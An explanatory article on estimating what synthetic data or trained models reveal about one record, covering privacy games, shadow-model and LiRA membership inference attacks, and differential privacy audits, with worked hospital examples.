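# Estimating how much a released dataset reveals about one record: shadow models, privacy games and differential privacy audits

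## What does it mean for a released dataset to disclose something about one record?

Organisations that hold private records often publish a *release* computed from them, such as a table of counts, a trained model, or a synthetic dataset (a table of invented records that imitates the statistics of the real ones). A release can reveal information about individual people in the private data. To estimate how much, researchers usually run the publishing procedure many times, sometimes with a certain person's record in the data and sometimes without it, and check how well an attacker who sees only the output can tell the two cases apart.

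Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 discharge records, with columns for age, sex, smoking, diagnosis and total charges, and publishes 1,000 synthetic patients in their place. One real patient had by far the largest bill of the year. Her row is the *target record*, the one whose exposure the hospital wants to estimate. It is a *member* of the private dataset, and a row outside that dataset is a *non-member*. The question is what the synthetic table reveals about her because her row was in the private dataset.

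### Population facts and her own contribution

Suppose the synthetic patients who smoke have lung cancer far more often than the rest. An insurer who knows that the woman smokes can now raise her premium. The release has harmed her, but her row contributed almost nothing to that harm, because the other 999 rows carry the same pattern. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, use a similar smoking study to define what a privacy guarantee should promise, which is that outsiders learn almost nothing about a person that they could not have inferred without her data.

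Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that any model that generalises makes accurate predictions about people whose records its builder never held. No choice of training data could protect those people, so a definition of disclosure that counted such predictions as breaches would rule out useful models altogether.

People still confuse what a dataset reveals through general patterns with what it reveals because one person's record is in it. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of North Carolina voters from surname and address. Their predictions were as accurate using census data with a modern privacy protection as using the older, less protected data, and they concluded that the new protection fell short. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy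 Violation* (2021) that such a predictor describes how names, places and ethnicity are related, and that its prediction changes when the voter moves house. Learning that a smoker has a raised cancer risk does not violate his privacy either, they wrote: "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a study of the 2020 US census, counts an unwanted inference as a breach only if including the person's record caused it.

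This rule leaves out some real harms. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) acknowledges that a person may strongly prefer that nobody had done the analysis, with or without her data. The rule also doesn't cover a secret about her that is contained in other people's rows. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) uses Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets *about* you and secrets *from* you. The guarantee covers only secrets from you, meaning the data point you hand over. This distinction is less clear in small groups. If the hospital treated three people with a rare disease, a statistic about patients with that disease is largely a statistic about each of them, and removing one row will change it a lot. In practice, the test is to remove the row, run the procedure again and see whether the releases look different.

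### How invented rows can carry a real one

A *generator* produces the synthetic rows in two steps. Fitting estimates from the private table how often values, and combinations of values, occur. Sampling then draws new rows at random from that estimate. The simplest generator tested in *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) counts the values in each column separately and fills each synthetic cell with an independent draw. A Bayesian network is designed to preserve some links between columns. For example, it might draw an age first, then a diagnosis from the frequencies among patients of that age, then a bill from the frequencies for that diagnosis.

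Neural generators learn their estimate without storing it as a table of frequencies. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce rows and another to tell those rows from real ones. A diffusion model adds noise to real rows step by step and learns to reverse the process, so it can turn pure noise into new rows.

A synthetic table can disclose something about a real patient because its generator was fitted to real records, even though, as vendors emphasize, none of the patients in the table exist. Suppose the hospital's generator sorts charges into bins and takes the upper limit of the top bin from the data. The charges column may run up to $2 million if her row is in the real data and only to $400,000 if it isn't. A synthetic patient with a $1.5 million bill would then reveal that her row was included.

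*Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaks records more crudely. It makes each new record by picking a point between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours, which yields near-duplicates wherever several similar people are in the data. The paper also shows why rules about the form of the output do not prevent leaks. The older standard of k-anonymity requires every published record to match at least k − 1 others, and a generator could meet it by printing each real record k times. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, warns that generating data synthetically does not by itself make it private.

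### Scoring an attack

A *membership inference attack* is a procedure that takes a release and guesses whether the target record was a member of the dataset. Membership can itself be sensitive, because the people in a dataset often share a trait. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) gives the example of statistics on the movements of Alzheimer's patients, where being in the data means having the disease. Protecting membership also protects the rest of the row, because if no attacker can tell whether the row was there, the release cannot have passed on its contents.

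Suppose the hospital runs its generator 200 times, 100 with her row and 100 without. The attack scores each release, with a higher score meaning the release looks more like one made with her row. The invented counts below show a moderately good attack.

| Score | Releases made with her row | Releases made without it |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 25 | 30 |
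| below 0.3 | 15 | 50 |

If the attack answers "member" whenever the score is above 0.6, it does so for 60 of the 100 releases made with her row, a *true positive rate* (TPR) of 0.60, and for 20 of the 100 made without it, a *false positive rate* (FPR) of 0.20. The difference, 0.40, is the attack's *advantage*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

The cut at 0.6 was arbitrary. A cut at 0.8 gives a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.05, and a cut at 0.3 gives 0.85 and 0.50. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible cut gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), and the area under it, the *AUC*, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is also the chance that a random release made with her row scores higher than a random release made without it, counting ties as half. Here it is about 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. No single number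 fully describes the attack, though. At the 0.8 cut, the advantage is only 0.25, but 30 out of 35 "member" answers are correct.

An attack that sees only the release, as here, is *black-box*. A *white-box* attack also sees the parameters of the fitted generator.

### Differential privacy

The hospital may want a limit that holds against every attack, including those that nobody has yet devised. *Differential privacy* (DP), which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets one. Write M for the publishing procedure, D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one record, and S for any set of possible releases. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

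$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

The probabilities come from randomness inside M, and D and D′ may swap places, so the inequality limits the change in both directions.

Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with bills above $1 million. The count is 1 with her row and 0 without it, so publishing the exact count exposes her. The standard remedy, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise whose scale is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by ε. One record changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 2 and the published figure is off by 2 on average. Any published figure is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely with her row as without it. This bound is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where it hardly limits what the figure can reveal about her.

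The parameter δ is a small probability that the factor e^ε need not cover. It should be far below 1/N, where N is the number of records. If D′ is D with one record replaced, publishing one randomly chosen patient's whole row would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

"Differ in one record" has two common meanings, and the choice between them is called the *adjacency* rule. Under add/remove adjacency, D′ has one record more or one fewer than D. Under replacement adjacency, the two datasets have the same size and one record differs. A replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so a procedure with a given ε (and δ = 0) under add/remove has at most 2ε under replacement. The value can actually double. If the hospital publishes a noisy count for each age group, adding a patient changes one count by 1, while swapping a patient of 30 for one of 70 changes two counts by 1 each. Annamalai,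 Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, give two as the typical factor between the rules, so an ε quoted without its adjacency rule is ambiguous.

Anything computed from a differentially private output keeps the guarantee, provided the computation does not use the private data again. This is the *post-processing* property. To prove it, let g be any fixed function of the release. Then g(M(D)) falls in a set S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of releases that g maps into S, and the inequality already covers that set. A randomized function is a random choice among fixed functions, and the inequality still holds after averaging over that choice.

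Synthetic data depends heavily on this property. PrivBayes, a generator that adds noise while it fits a Bayesian network, can then draw any number of synthetic rows without further privacy loss. An attack is also a function of the release. If S is the set of releases for which the attack outputs "member", the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, whatever computing power or outside knowledge the attacker has.

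### From DNA pools to synthetic patients

The experiments grew out of genetics. Studies that look for disease genes used to publish how common each variant was among their participants at several hundred thousand positions in the genome, on the assumption that these averages hid the individuals. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that this assumption was wrong. At each position they tested whether a person's own variants were closer to the frequencies in the pool or to those in a reference population of similar ancestry. One position provides almost no evidence, but the small shifts add up over 500,000 positions. In pools of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor with no false positives, including people who had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures it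 also flagged contributors' relatives, which shows that one person's data can contain a secret about another.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, quickly responded by closing public access even to the aggregate frequencies (Church, Heeney and colleagues, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, 2009). In 2018, NIH changed course. It judged the risk of open access low, but kept extra protection for studies of, for example, isolated populations or stigmatising traits (*Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, 2018).

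Homer and colleagues could write down a formula for their test because they knew how adding one person changes an average. Nobody has such a formula for a complicated model. Shokri and colleagues instead trained copies of the model under attack, called *shadow models*, on *auxiliary data*, which the attacker holds and which comes from a similar population. Since they knew which records each copy had seen, they could train a classifier to recognise whether a record was in a model's training data. On models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's machine-learning service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy was above 70%.

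Pyrgelis and colleagues studied published counts of how many people were at each place in each hour. They framed the attack as a *privacy game*, in which a challenger secretly includes or omits the target and the attacker guesses which. An attacker who knew the whereabouts of some users, including the target, reached an AUC of up to 0.83 for groups of 100 people. An attacker who had counts for earlier groups, each labelled with whether it included the target, reached up to 1.0 even for groups of 9,500. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) argues that this second attacker is unlikely in practice, because the attack requires hundreds of labelled aggregates and nobody has a reason to publish the labels.

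Stadler and colleagues then trained shadow copies of generators and attacked the synthetic tables themselves, using the Texas hospital data among others. Randomly chosen records were almost fully protected, but outliers, such as patients with very high charges, often were not. For one of these patients, synthetic data from a GAN gave almost no protection, with an attack advantage above 0.99.

### A ceiling from proofs, a floor from attacks

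A proof gives an upper bound on ε, the *theoretical epsilon*, that holds for every attack on every dataset. An attack gives a lower bound, the *empirical epsilon*. In the hospital's table, the TPR of 0.60 is three times the FPR of 0.20, so if these rates were exact and δ were 0, ε would have to be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. An audit is *tight* when its empirical epsilon is close to the theoretical one.

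A low floor may mean that the release leaks little, or only that the attack was poor. Pyrgelis and colleagues tested counts with differentially private noise. A classifier trained on clean counts did badly against the noisy ones, so the noise seemed to protect people well. Training the classifier on noisy counts cut this apparent protection by up to 83%, though the mechanism had not changed. An audit that fails to refute a guarantee shows only that one attack found no violation on the datasets it tried. Annamalai and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that clients can then be assured, at some level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies the guarantee.

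An attack that succeeds more often than the proof allows is much more conclusive. Once sampling error is ruled out, either the proof is wrong or the code does not do what the proof describes. Stadler and colleagues found this problem in public implementations of PrivBayes and of PATE-GAN, a differentially private GAN. Both programs read column ranges and categories directly from the private table, much like the hospital's $2 million limit, and neither proof covered that step.

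## How does a privacy game turn disclosure into a measurable quantity?

The hospital cannot measure its patient's exposure by attacking the one synthetic table it has already published. If her row went into that table, an attack that always answers "member" is right without looking at anything. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that the set-up must not fix the correct answer in advance, because an attacker with that answer built in would always win. A privacy game therefore repeats the whole release, and a secret coin toss decides each time whether her row goes in. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the format from cryptography, where such games define what it means for a system to be secure.

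### One round of the linkability game

Stadler and colleagues call their version the linkability game because it models the risk that someone links a known person to a sensitive dataset. Suppose a hospital has a private table of n = 1,000 rows and publishes m = 1,000 synthetic ones. One round then goes as follows.

1. The attacker picks a target record and gives it to the challenger, who plays the part of the hospital.
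2. The challenger draws n − 1 = 999 records at random from the population.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
4. On heads, the challenger adds the target to the 999 records. On tails, the challenger adds another random record from the population instead.
5. The challenger fits the generator to the 1,000 records and samples 1,000 synthetic rows.
6. The challenger sends the attacker either the synthetic table or, for comparison, the real one, and says which it is.
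7. The attacker guesses whether the target was among the 1,000 real records.

The substitute in step 4 keeps the private table at 1,000 rows. If the challenger added nobody on tails, and the hospital always published one synthetic row per real row, the attacker could win every round by counting the published rows.

The attacker has the target's complete row, the generator's training procedure, the sizes n and m, and a separate sample of records from the same population (10,000 of them in Stadler and colleagues' experiments). She doesn't know the other 999 records, which change in every round, and she sees only one synthetic table, not the fitted generator.

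### From guesses to a score

The coin is fair, so the target is a member in half of the rounds. The attacker is right when she answers "member" in a member round, which happens at the true positive rate, or "non-member" in a non-member round, which happens at one minus the false positive rate:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \tfrac12\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac12\,(1-\text{FPR}).$$

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives the advantage:

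$$2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

Suppose the hospital plays 200 rounds, 100 with her row and 100 without. The attack answers "member" in 70 of the rounds with her row and 20 of the rounds without it. It is right 70 + 80 = 150 times out of 200, or 75% of the time, so its advantage is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate gives the same result, 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.5.

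Stadler and colleagues took this score from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). The older paper is the better place to check the formula, because Stadler and colleagues misprint the second term as the chance of a *correct* guess when the target is absent. In this example, that would give 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10.

Accuracy would be a poor measure, because it depends on how often the target is a member. If the target were a member in only 10% of rounds, the same attack would be right in 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 79% of them, while an attacker who always answered "non-member" would be right in 90%. Salem and colleagues give the general correction. If P is the attacker's success rate and G is the rate the attacker could reach without the release, the advantage is (P − G)/(1 − G), which becomes 2P − 1 when the odds are even. They add that the advantage at even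 odds is an upper limit on the advantage at any other odds, so deciding membership with a fair coin is the cautious choice.

The real tables in step 6 provide a reference point. An attacker who holds the real table just looks for the row, so her advantage is 1. Stadler and colleagues define the *privacy gain* of a synthetic table as the advantage against the real data minus the advantage against the synthetic data, which comes to

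$$\text{privacy gain} = 1 - \text{advantage}.$$

In the example the gain is 0.5. A gain of 0 would mean that the synthetic table exposes her membership as fully as the real one, and a gain of 1 would mean that this attacker learns nothing about her membership.

Any release procedure can take the generator's place in step 5, so the gain can be used to compare quite different methods. Stadler and colleagues tested a conventional anonymisation procedure, modelled on one from NHS England, on five outliers from the Texas hospital data. The procedure groups categories, caps large numbers and deletes rows with rare values. Two outliers had a gain of at least 0.8 against every attack, probably because the procedure tends to delete rows like theirs. The other three had a gain of 0.3 or less against at least one attack.

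Differential privacy limits the advantage. When δ = 0, the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, so TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR ≤ e^ε − 1. Yeom and colleagues proved this bound. At ε = 0.1 the advantage cannot exceed 0.105. The ε must be for replacement adjacency, because the linkability game swaps the target for another person. A generator with ε = 0.1 under add/remove adjacency may have an ε as high as 0.2 for a swap, which raises the bound to 0.22. Above ε = 0.69 the bound is greater than 1, so it no longer limits the advantage.

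### An attacker who knows every other record

A DP guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including unrealistic ones. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) uses a *DP distinguishing game* to test such guarantees in six implementations of private generators. The attacker chooses the target record and all the other records. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to include the target, runs the generator on the resulting dataset, and returns the output. This version tests add/remove adjacency. If the generator's guarantee concerns replacement instead, the attacker chooses two records and the coin decides which one joins the rest.

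Either way, the attacker holds both candidate datasets, and only the coin and the generator's random draws are secret. This can greatly change the attacker's advantage, even for the same patient and the same statistic. Suppose that the hospital publishes only the exact total of all its bills, and that the target's bill is $2 million. If ordinary bills have a standard deviation of $63,000, the total of 999 of them has a standard deviation of about $2 million (63,000 × √999). In the linkability game, the target's bill therefore shifts the total by about one standard deviation. If the totals follow a bell curve, the best possible attack has an advantage of about 0.38. In the DP distinguishing game, the attacker's advantage is 1, because the attacker knows the other 999 bills and can subtract them from the total to see whether $2 million is left.

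Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro also let the attacker pick datasets that leak as much as possible. Some had only three columns and two records besides the target. In others, the target appeared once in one dataset and twice in its neighbour. The procedure may leak far less on the hospital's 1,000 real rows, so the result describes its worst case rather than this patient's exposure. This is still the right experiment for testing a proof, because one violation on any pair of neighbouring datasets refutes it.

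### One model, many records

The linkability and DP distinguishing games are both *record-specific*, meaning they hold the target record fixed and compare releases made with and without it. Much of the work on trained models instead uses a *model-specific* game, which holds one model fixed and has the attacker sort records into members and non-members. *Lost in the Averages* (Krčo, Guépin and colleagues, 2025) notes that record-specific games are the usual choice for synthetic tables because attackers build a separate attack for each record.

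The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, applied the model-specific format to tabular data in a contest at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning. The contest used a Czech bank's transaction records and 20 trained diffusion models. For each model, contestants received 200 records and had to identify the 100 that had been in its training data.

Testing many records against one model takes much less computation, but it can miss the risk to the patient the hospital cares about. Suppose an attack correctly identifies the patient with the largest bill as a member every time and flips a coin for the other 999 members and for all non-members. Its true positive rate is 0.5005 and its false positive rate is 0.5, so its advantage is 0.0005. In a record-specific game with her as the target, the same attack could have an advantage close to 1.

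The choice of non-members also matters more here, since the records differ between the two cases. In an extreme example from Salem and colleagues, half of all records in the population are identical, such as a routine check-up that the hospital always codes the same way. The private table almost certainly contains that row. If the challenger draws non-members only from records outside the table, the row almost never appears as a non-member, and an attacker who answers "member" whenever she sees it has an advantage of nearly 0.5 without looking at the model. Yeom and colleagues avoid this by drawing non-members from the whole population, even though a few of them may also be in the table. In the linkability game, the attacker faces the same target whichever way the coin falls, so she can't infer the answer from the record alone.

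| | Linkability game | DP distinguishing game | Fixed-model game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | The attacker | The attacker, who also chooses the other records | The challenger, at random from members and non-members |
| What does the attacker know beforehand? | The target, the procedure and similar records | Both candidate datasets in full | The record to judge and, usually, similar records |
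| What does she see? | One synthetic table | A synthetic table, sometimes also the fitted generator | One trained model or its output |
| What varies between rounds, besides the coin? | The other records and the generator's randomness | The generator's randomness | The record |
| What does the advantage describe? | One record, averaged over datasets it might have joined | One record in one dataset, often the worst the auditor can find | One model, averaged over records |

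*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) derives variants of the privacy game from one template by specifying which random seeds stay fixed and which are fresh in every round. If every seed is fresh, as in Yeom and colleagues' original experiment, the attacker's advantage is an average over models and records, so it does not describe a particular person or release. Another variant fixes the target and the rest of the dataset without revealing the dataset to the attacker, so the result is not averaged over tables the hospital never had.

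Salem and colleagues also classify games by how the target is chosen. A random target measures average privacy, a given target measures that individual's privacy, and a target chosen by the attacker measures the worst case. The rules of the linkability game let the attacker choose, but Stadler and colleagues supplied ten targets for each dataset, five chosen at random and five outliers picked by hand. Each privacy gain they report is for one given record, and other records in the population may have a lower gain than any of the ten. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro came closer to the worst case by shortlisting 100 vulnerable records, running a small attack on each with 64 repetitions, and keeping the record with the highest AUC.

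### Three levels of access

An advantage also depends on how much of the procedure the attacker can see. The lowest level, *black-box* access, means different things for models and synthetic data. An attacker can usually send a model chosen inputs and read its answers, sometimes with confidence scores, but someone who downloads the hospital's table has 1,000 fixed rows and cannot request more. Partly to avoid this confusion, Annamalai and colleagues prefer the term "end-to-end" in their 2025 survey of audits for tests that only feed in data and observe the final output.

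A *white-box* attacker can also read the generator's parameters. MST, a private generator, builds synthetic rows from noisy counts of the values in the real table, and these noisy counts are its parameters. An attacker who holds both candidate datasets can compute the exact counts for one of them and add up their differences from the noisy counts. If that dataset was the real input, the differences are only the noise MST added. The attacker then uses a classifier trained on simulated runs to predict whether the total comes from noise alone. At a theoretical epsilon of 4, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro obtained an empirical epsilon of 3.10 for MST with this kind of attack, compared with 0.00 with black-box access.

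An *active white-box* attacker also interferes with the generator's training. The attack suits neural generators, which learn in many small steps. At each step, every record in use contributes a *gradient*, a list of proposed changes to the network's parameters. The training code limits the size of each gradient, adds them up and adds noise. The attacker replaces the target's gradient with a canary that is zero in all but one entry. After each step she measures how far the matching parameter has moved in the canary's direction, and she adds up these movements to get her score. For one implementation of DPWGAN, a GAN trained with noise, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro needed this attack to get an empirical epsilon of about 3 at a theoretical epsilon of 4. The black-box attack again gave an empirical epsilon of 0.00.

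If the hospital publishes only synthetic rows, their recipients cannot tamper with the training in this way or see the noisy counts. A DP proof still covers attackers who can, because the algorithm adds noise while it fits the generator. The guarantee therefore holds even against someone who reads every fitted parameter, and the synthetic rows inherit it by post-processing.

The gap between proof and practice is often wider for neural networks. The standard private training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits the gradients and adds noise to them as described above. Its usual proof assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, although most developers release only the last one. According to the 2025 survey, researchers make this assumption because they have only limited means of proving a guarantee for the final model alone.

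So a generator with a proven epsilon of 4 may leak much less than that to people who see only its rows, and the black-box result of 0.00 for MST does not conflict with the proof. The hospital should test for leakage under the access it grants. If it plans to share the fitted generator, for instance to let a partner hospital draw its own synthetic patients, it can learn little about the risk from a black-box result.

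## How does a shadow-model attack tell whether a record was used?

A privacy game does not specify how the attacker should reach a guess. She has 1,000 synthetic patients, and nothing in the table marks which rows, if any, the target influenced. A shadow-model attack therefore simulates the release on auxiliary data and trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into labelled groups, on the results. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, call such attacks the state of the art for synthetic tables, though they propose a substitute that needs less computation.

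### Rehearsing the release

Suppose the attacker has 10,000 discharge records from other hospitals as auxiliary data, none of which is the target's.

1. She draws 999 records at random from the auxiliary data, and repeats this several thousand times to get several thousand tables.
2. She adds the target's row to half of the tables and a random auxiliary record to each of the others. Every table now has 1,000 rows and a label, "in" or "out".
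3. She fits the generator to each table and samples 1,000 synthetic rows from it. The result is a shadow release.
4. She reduces each shadow release to a fixed list of numbers, its *features*, such as the average bill or the share of smokers.
5. She trains a classifier to predict the label from the features.
6. She computes the same features from the hospital's published table. The classifier returns a score, and she answers "member" if the score is above her cut.

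Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, used 4,000 shadow releases for each target. To test the attack, they played 200 rounds of the privacy game with tables drawn from a separate pool of real records, so the classifier was never tested on a table it had trained on. They used one classifier for all 200 rounds because the target stayed the same.

Stadler and colleagues fitted ten shadow generators and sampled several synthetic tables from each. This saves time, but tables from the same fitted generator share its peculiarities, so the classifier learns less from them than from the same number of tables produced by independent runs. They also add the target to a full table, which makes the "in" tables one row longer than the "out" tables. Step 2 instead swaps one row for another, which matches the linkability game.

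### One rare category

To see what the classifier can learn, suppose a simple generator draws every synthetic cell independently from its column's frequencies. The target has a diagnosis code that no one else in the hospital or the auxiliary data has.

If her row is in the private table, the code has a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Each synthetic row misses it with probability 0.999, so

$$\Pr[\text{code appears}\mid\text{in}] = 1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

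If her row is not in the table, the frequency is zero and the code never appears.

An attacker who rehearses this 4,000 times will find the code in about 1,260 of the 2,000 "in" releases and none of the "out" releases. Her classifier will learn to answer "member" when the code appears. That rule has a true positive rate of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 0, so its advantage is 0.63. Its AUC is 0.82, because the 37% of "in" releases without the code tie with the "out" releases, and a tie counts as half.

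She may still have been a member even if the code is missing from the table. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance that she was a member drops only to 0.37/1.37, or 27%. The chance that the code appears depends heavily on the number of published rows, rising from 10% with 100 synthetic rows to 99% with 5,000.

The target quickly becomes harder to detect as more patients share the code. If five others have it, the synthetic table contains six such rows on average with the target and five without her, but sampling alone typically shifts the count by about two. The best rule is then to answer "member" when the count is six or more. This rule correctly identifies 55% of members but also flags 38% of non-members, an advantage of 0.17.

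### What to measure in a synthetic table

In the original shadow-model attack by Shokri and colleagues, the classifier read a short list of probabilities for each record, one for each answer the attacked model could give. A synthetic table is a harder input. One with 1,000 rows and 15 columns has 15,000 cells, the order of its rows means nothing, and most of the difference between two such tables comes from random sampling. A few thousand labelled examples are too few for the classifier to detect one patient's influence from the raw cells, so the attacker condenses each table first.

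According to Stadler and colleagues, a feature is useful only if the target's presence noticeably changes it in the real data and the generator preserves it in the synthetic data. The main choices of features differ in which traces of the target they can detect.

| Features | What the attacker computes from each synthetic table | A trace they can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Figures such as each column's mean and standard deviation | One very large bill |
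| Histograms | The share of rows with each value, column by column | One rare diagnosis |
| Correlations | How strongly each pair of columns moves together | A patient who breaks the usual pattern |
| Targeted counting queries | The share of rows that match the target on chosen columns | A rare combination of ordinary values |

Stadler and colleagues tested the first three kinds of feature, and none was best everywhere. On Adult, a benchmark table of US census records, they attacked a generator that draws every column independently. With summary statistics, the most exposed record had a privacy gain of 0.64. With correlations, a different record was the most exposed, and its gain was below 0.32. Columns drawn independently are correlated only by chance, so it is more likely that the correlation features also react to changes in a single column, such as whether a rare category occurs at all.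 Stadler and colleagues write that such a generator may still reproduce strong correlations, but it cannot do so systematically. A hospital that had tried only summary statistics would have greatly underestimated the risk.

These three sets of features are the same whoever the target is. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, a toolbox of attacks on synthetic data, built features from the target's own values instead. Write t for the target's row, S for a randomly chosen set of columns and D for the synthetic table. The targeted counting query is

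$$Q_{t,S}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\{x_s=t_s\ \text{for all}\ s\in S\},$$

the share of synthetic rows that agree with the target on every column in S. If the target is a woman over 85 with lung cancer, the queries count the women, the patients over 85, the women over 85, the patients over 85 with lung cancer, and so on.

Combinations matter because a patient can be unique without having any rare value. Suppose that, counting her, 40 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are over 85 and 20 have lung cancer, but she is the only one in both groups. A Bayesian network that draws a diagnosis from the frequencies for each age group will produce, on average, one synthetic patient over 85 with lung cancer if her row was in the data, and none if it was not. The attacker's advantage is 0.63, as in the rare-category case. If the generator draws the columns independently, the expected number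 is 0.80 with her (1,000 × 0.040 × 0.020) and 0.74 without her, so counting these patients barely helps the attacker. The attacker need not work out beforehand which combinations the generator preserves, because the classifier can find them using the labels from the rehearsals.

Meeus and colleagues likewise say the method works because, when the generator preserves a count, the answer is larger by one on average if the target was in the data. They sampled 100,000 queries, and for numerical columns they counted the rows at or below the target's value. Their classifier was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees.

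Searching the synthetic table for an exact copy of the target's row is the query that uses every column. Houssiau and colleagues point out that a copy is not in itself a leak. If the row describes a routine check-up, a generator may well produce it without having been trained on it. The copy is a leak only if it is more likely to appear when the target's row was in the private table than when it was not.

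Against the private generator MST, Houssiau and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.70 with the query-based attack and 0.63 with the attack of Stadler and colleagues. They tested a single target and assumed an attacker who knew both candidate datasets, but Meeus and colleagues later found that the query-based attack outperformed the alternatives throughout their experiments. One alternative is a neural network that reads the synthetic rows directly, without hand-made features, and learns which of them to weigh most. Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic is all you need*, ran both attacks on records selected for their vulnerability. The query-based attack guessed correctly about 77% of the time and the neural network about 72%. The type of classifier matters less than the features. Stadler and colleagues got similar results with three types.

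### Comparing two distributions: the LiRA attack

An attacker who can reduce the release to a single score for the target does not need to train a classifier. She can compare the score from the real release with the scores from her simulated releases, made with the target ("in") and without it ("out"), and see which group it fits better. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, uses this idea. Carlini, Chien and colleagues designed it for trained models in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021).

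LiRA is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, among all tests with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest true positive rate uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the record was in the training data divided by its probability if the record was not. For a neural network, the full observation would be its whole behaviour, and nobody can write down the probability of that. Carlini and colleagues therefore use only the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer for the target record.

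Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so they stretch the scale with

$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

after which the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker computes φ for each "in" shadow model and takes the mean and variance, then does the same for the "out" models. The test statistic is the height of the "in" curve at the score of the real model, divided by the height of the "out" curve:

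$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

Suppose the hospital publishes a model that predicts diagnoses, and the model gives the correct diagnosis of an unusual patient a probability of 0.97, so φ is 3.5. Her scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1 among shadow models trained with her row, and 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5 among those trained without it. At 3.5, the two curves have heights of 0.352 and 0.066, a ratio of 5.3 in favour of membership. The model is also 97% sure of a routine patient's diagnosis, but his scores average 4 with his row and 3.8 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. His ratio is 0.92, slightly against membership, and it is close to 1 because models predict his diagnosis well with or without his row.

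An attack that applies one threshold to every record's score treats these two patients alike. Carlini and colleagues compared such an attack with LiRA on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their overall accuracy was fairly close, at 59.4% for the single threshold and 63.8% for LiRA. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold identified none of the members, while LiRA identified 8.4%.

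If the attacker assumes that scores follow bell curves, she has only four numbers to estimate per record. With this assumption, Carlini and colleagues matched the attack of Ye and colleagues, which doesn't make it, using 400 times fewer shadow models. Their "offline" version uses only "out" models, so the attacker can train everything before she knows whom she will target. She then asks how unusual the observed score would be for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

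These results came from conditions that favoured the attack. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) trained models with the usual measures against overfitting, and LiRA became significantly weaker. They also set the attack's threshold from the shadow models alone, instead of using the true membership labels, which a real attacker would not have. The false positive rate then missed its intended level, and "member" answers were often less reliable. An auditor who runs the privacy game knows the labels and can choose the best threshold afterwards, so the reported rates may overstate the attack's success.

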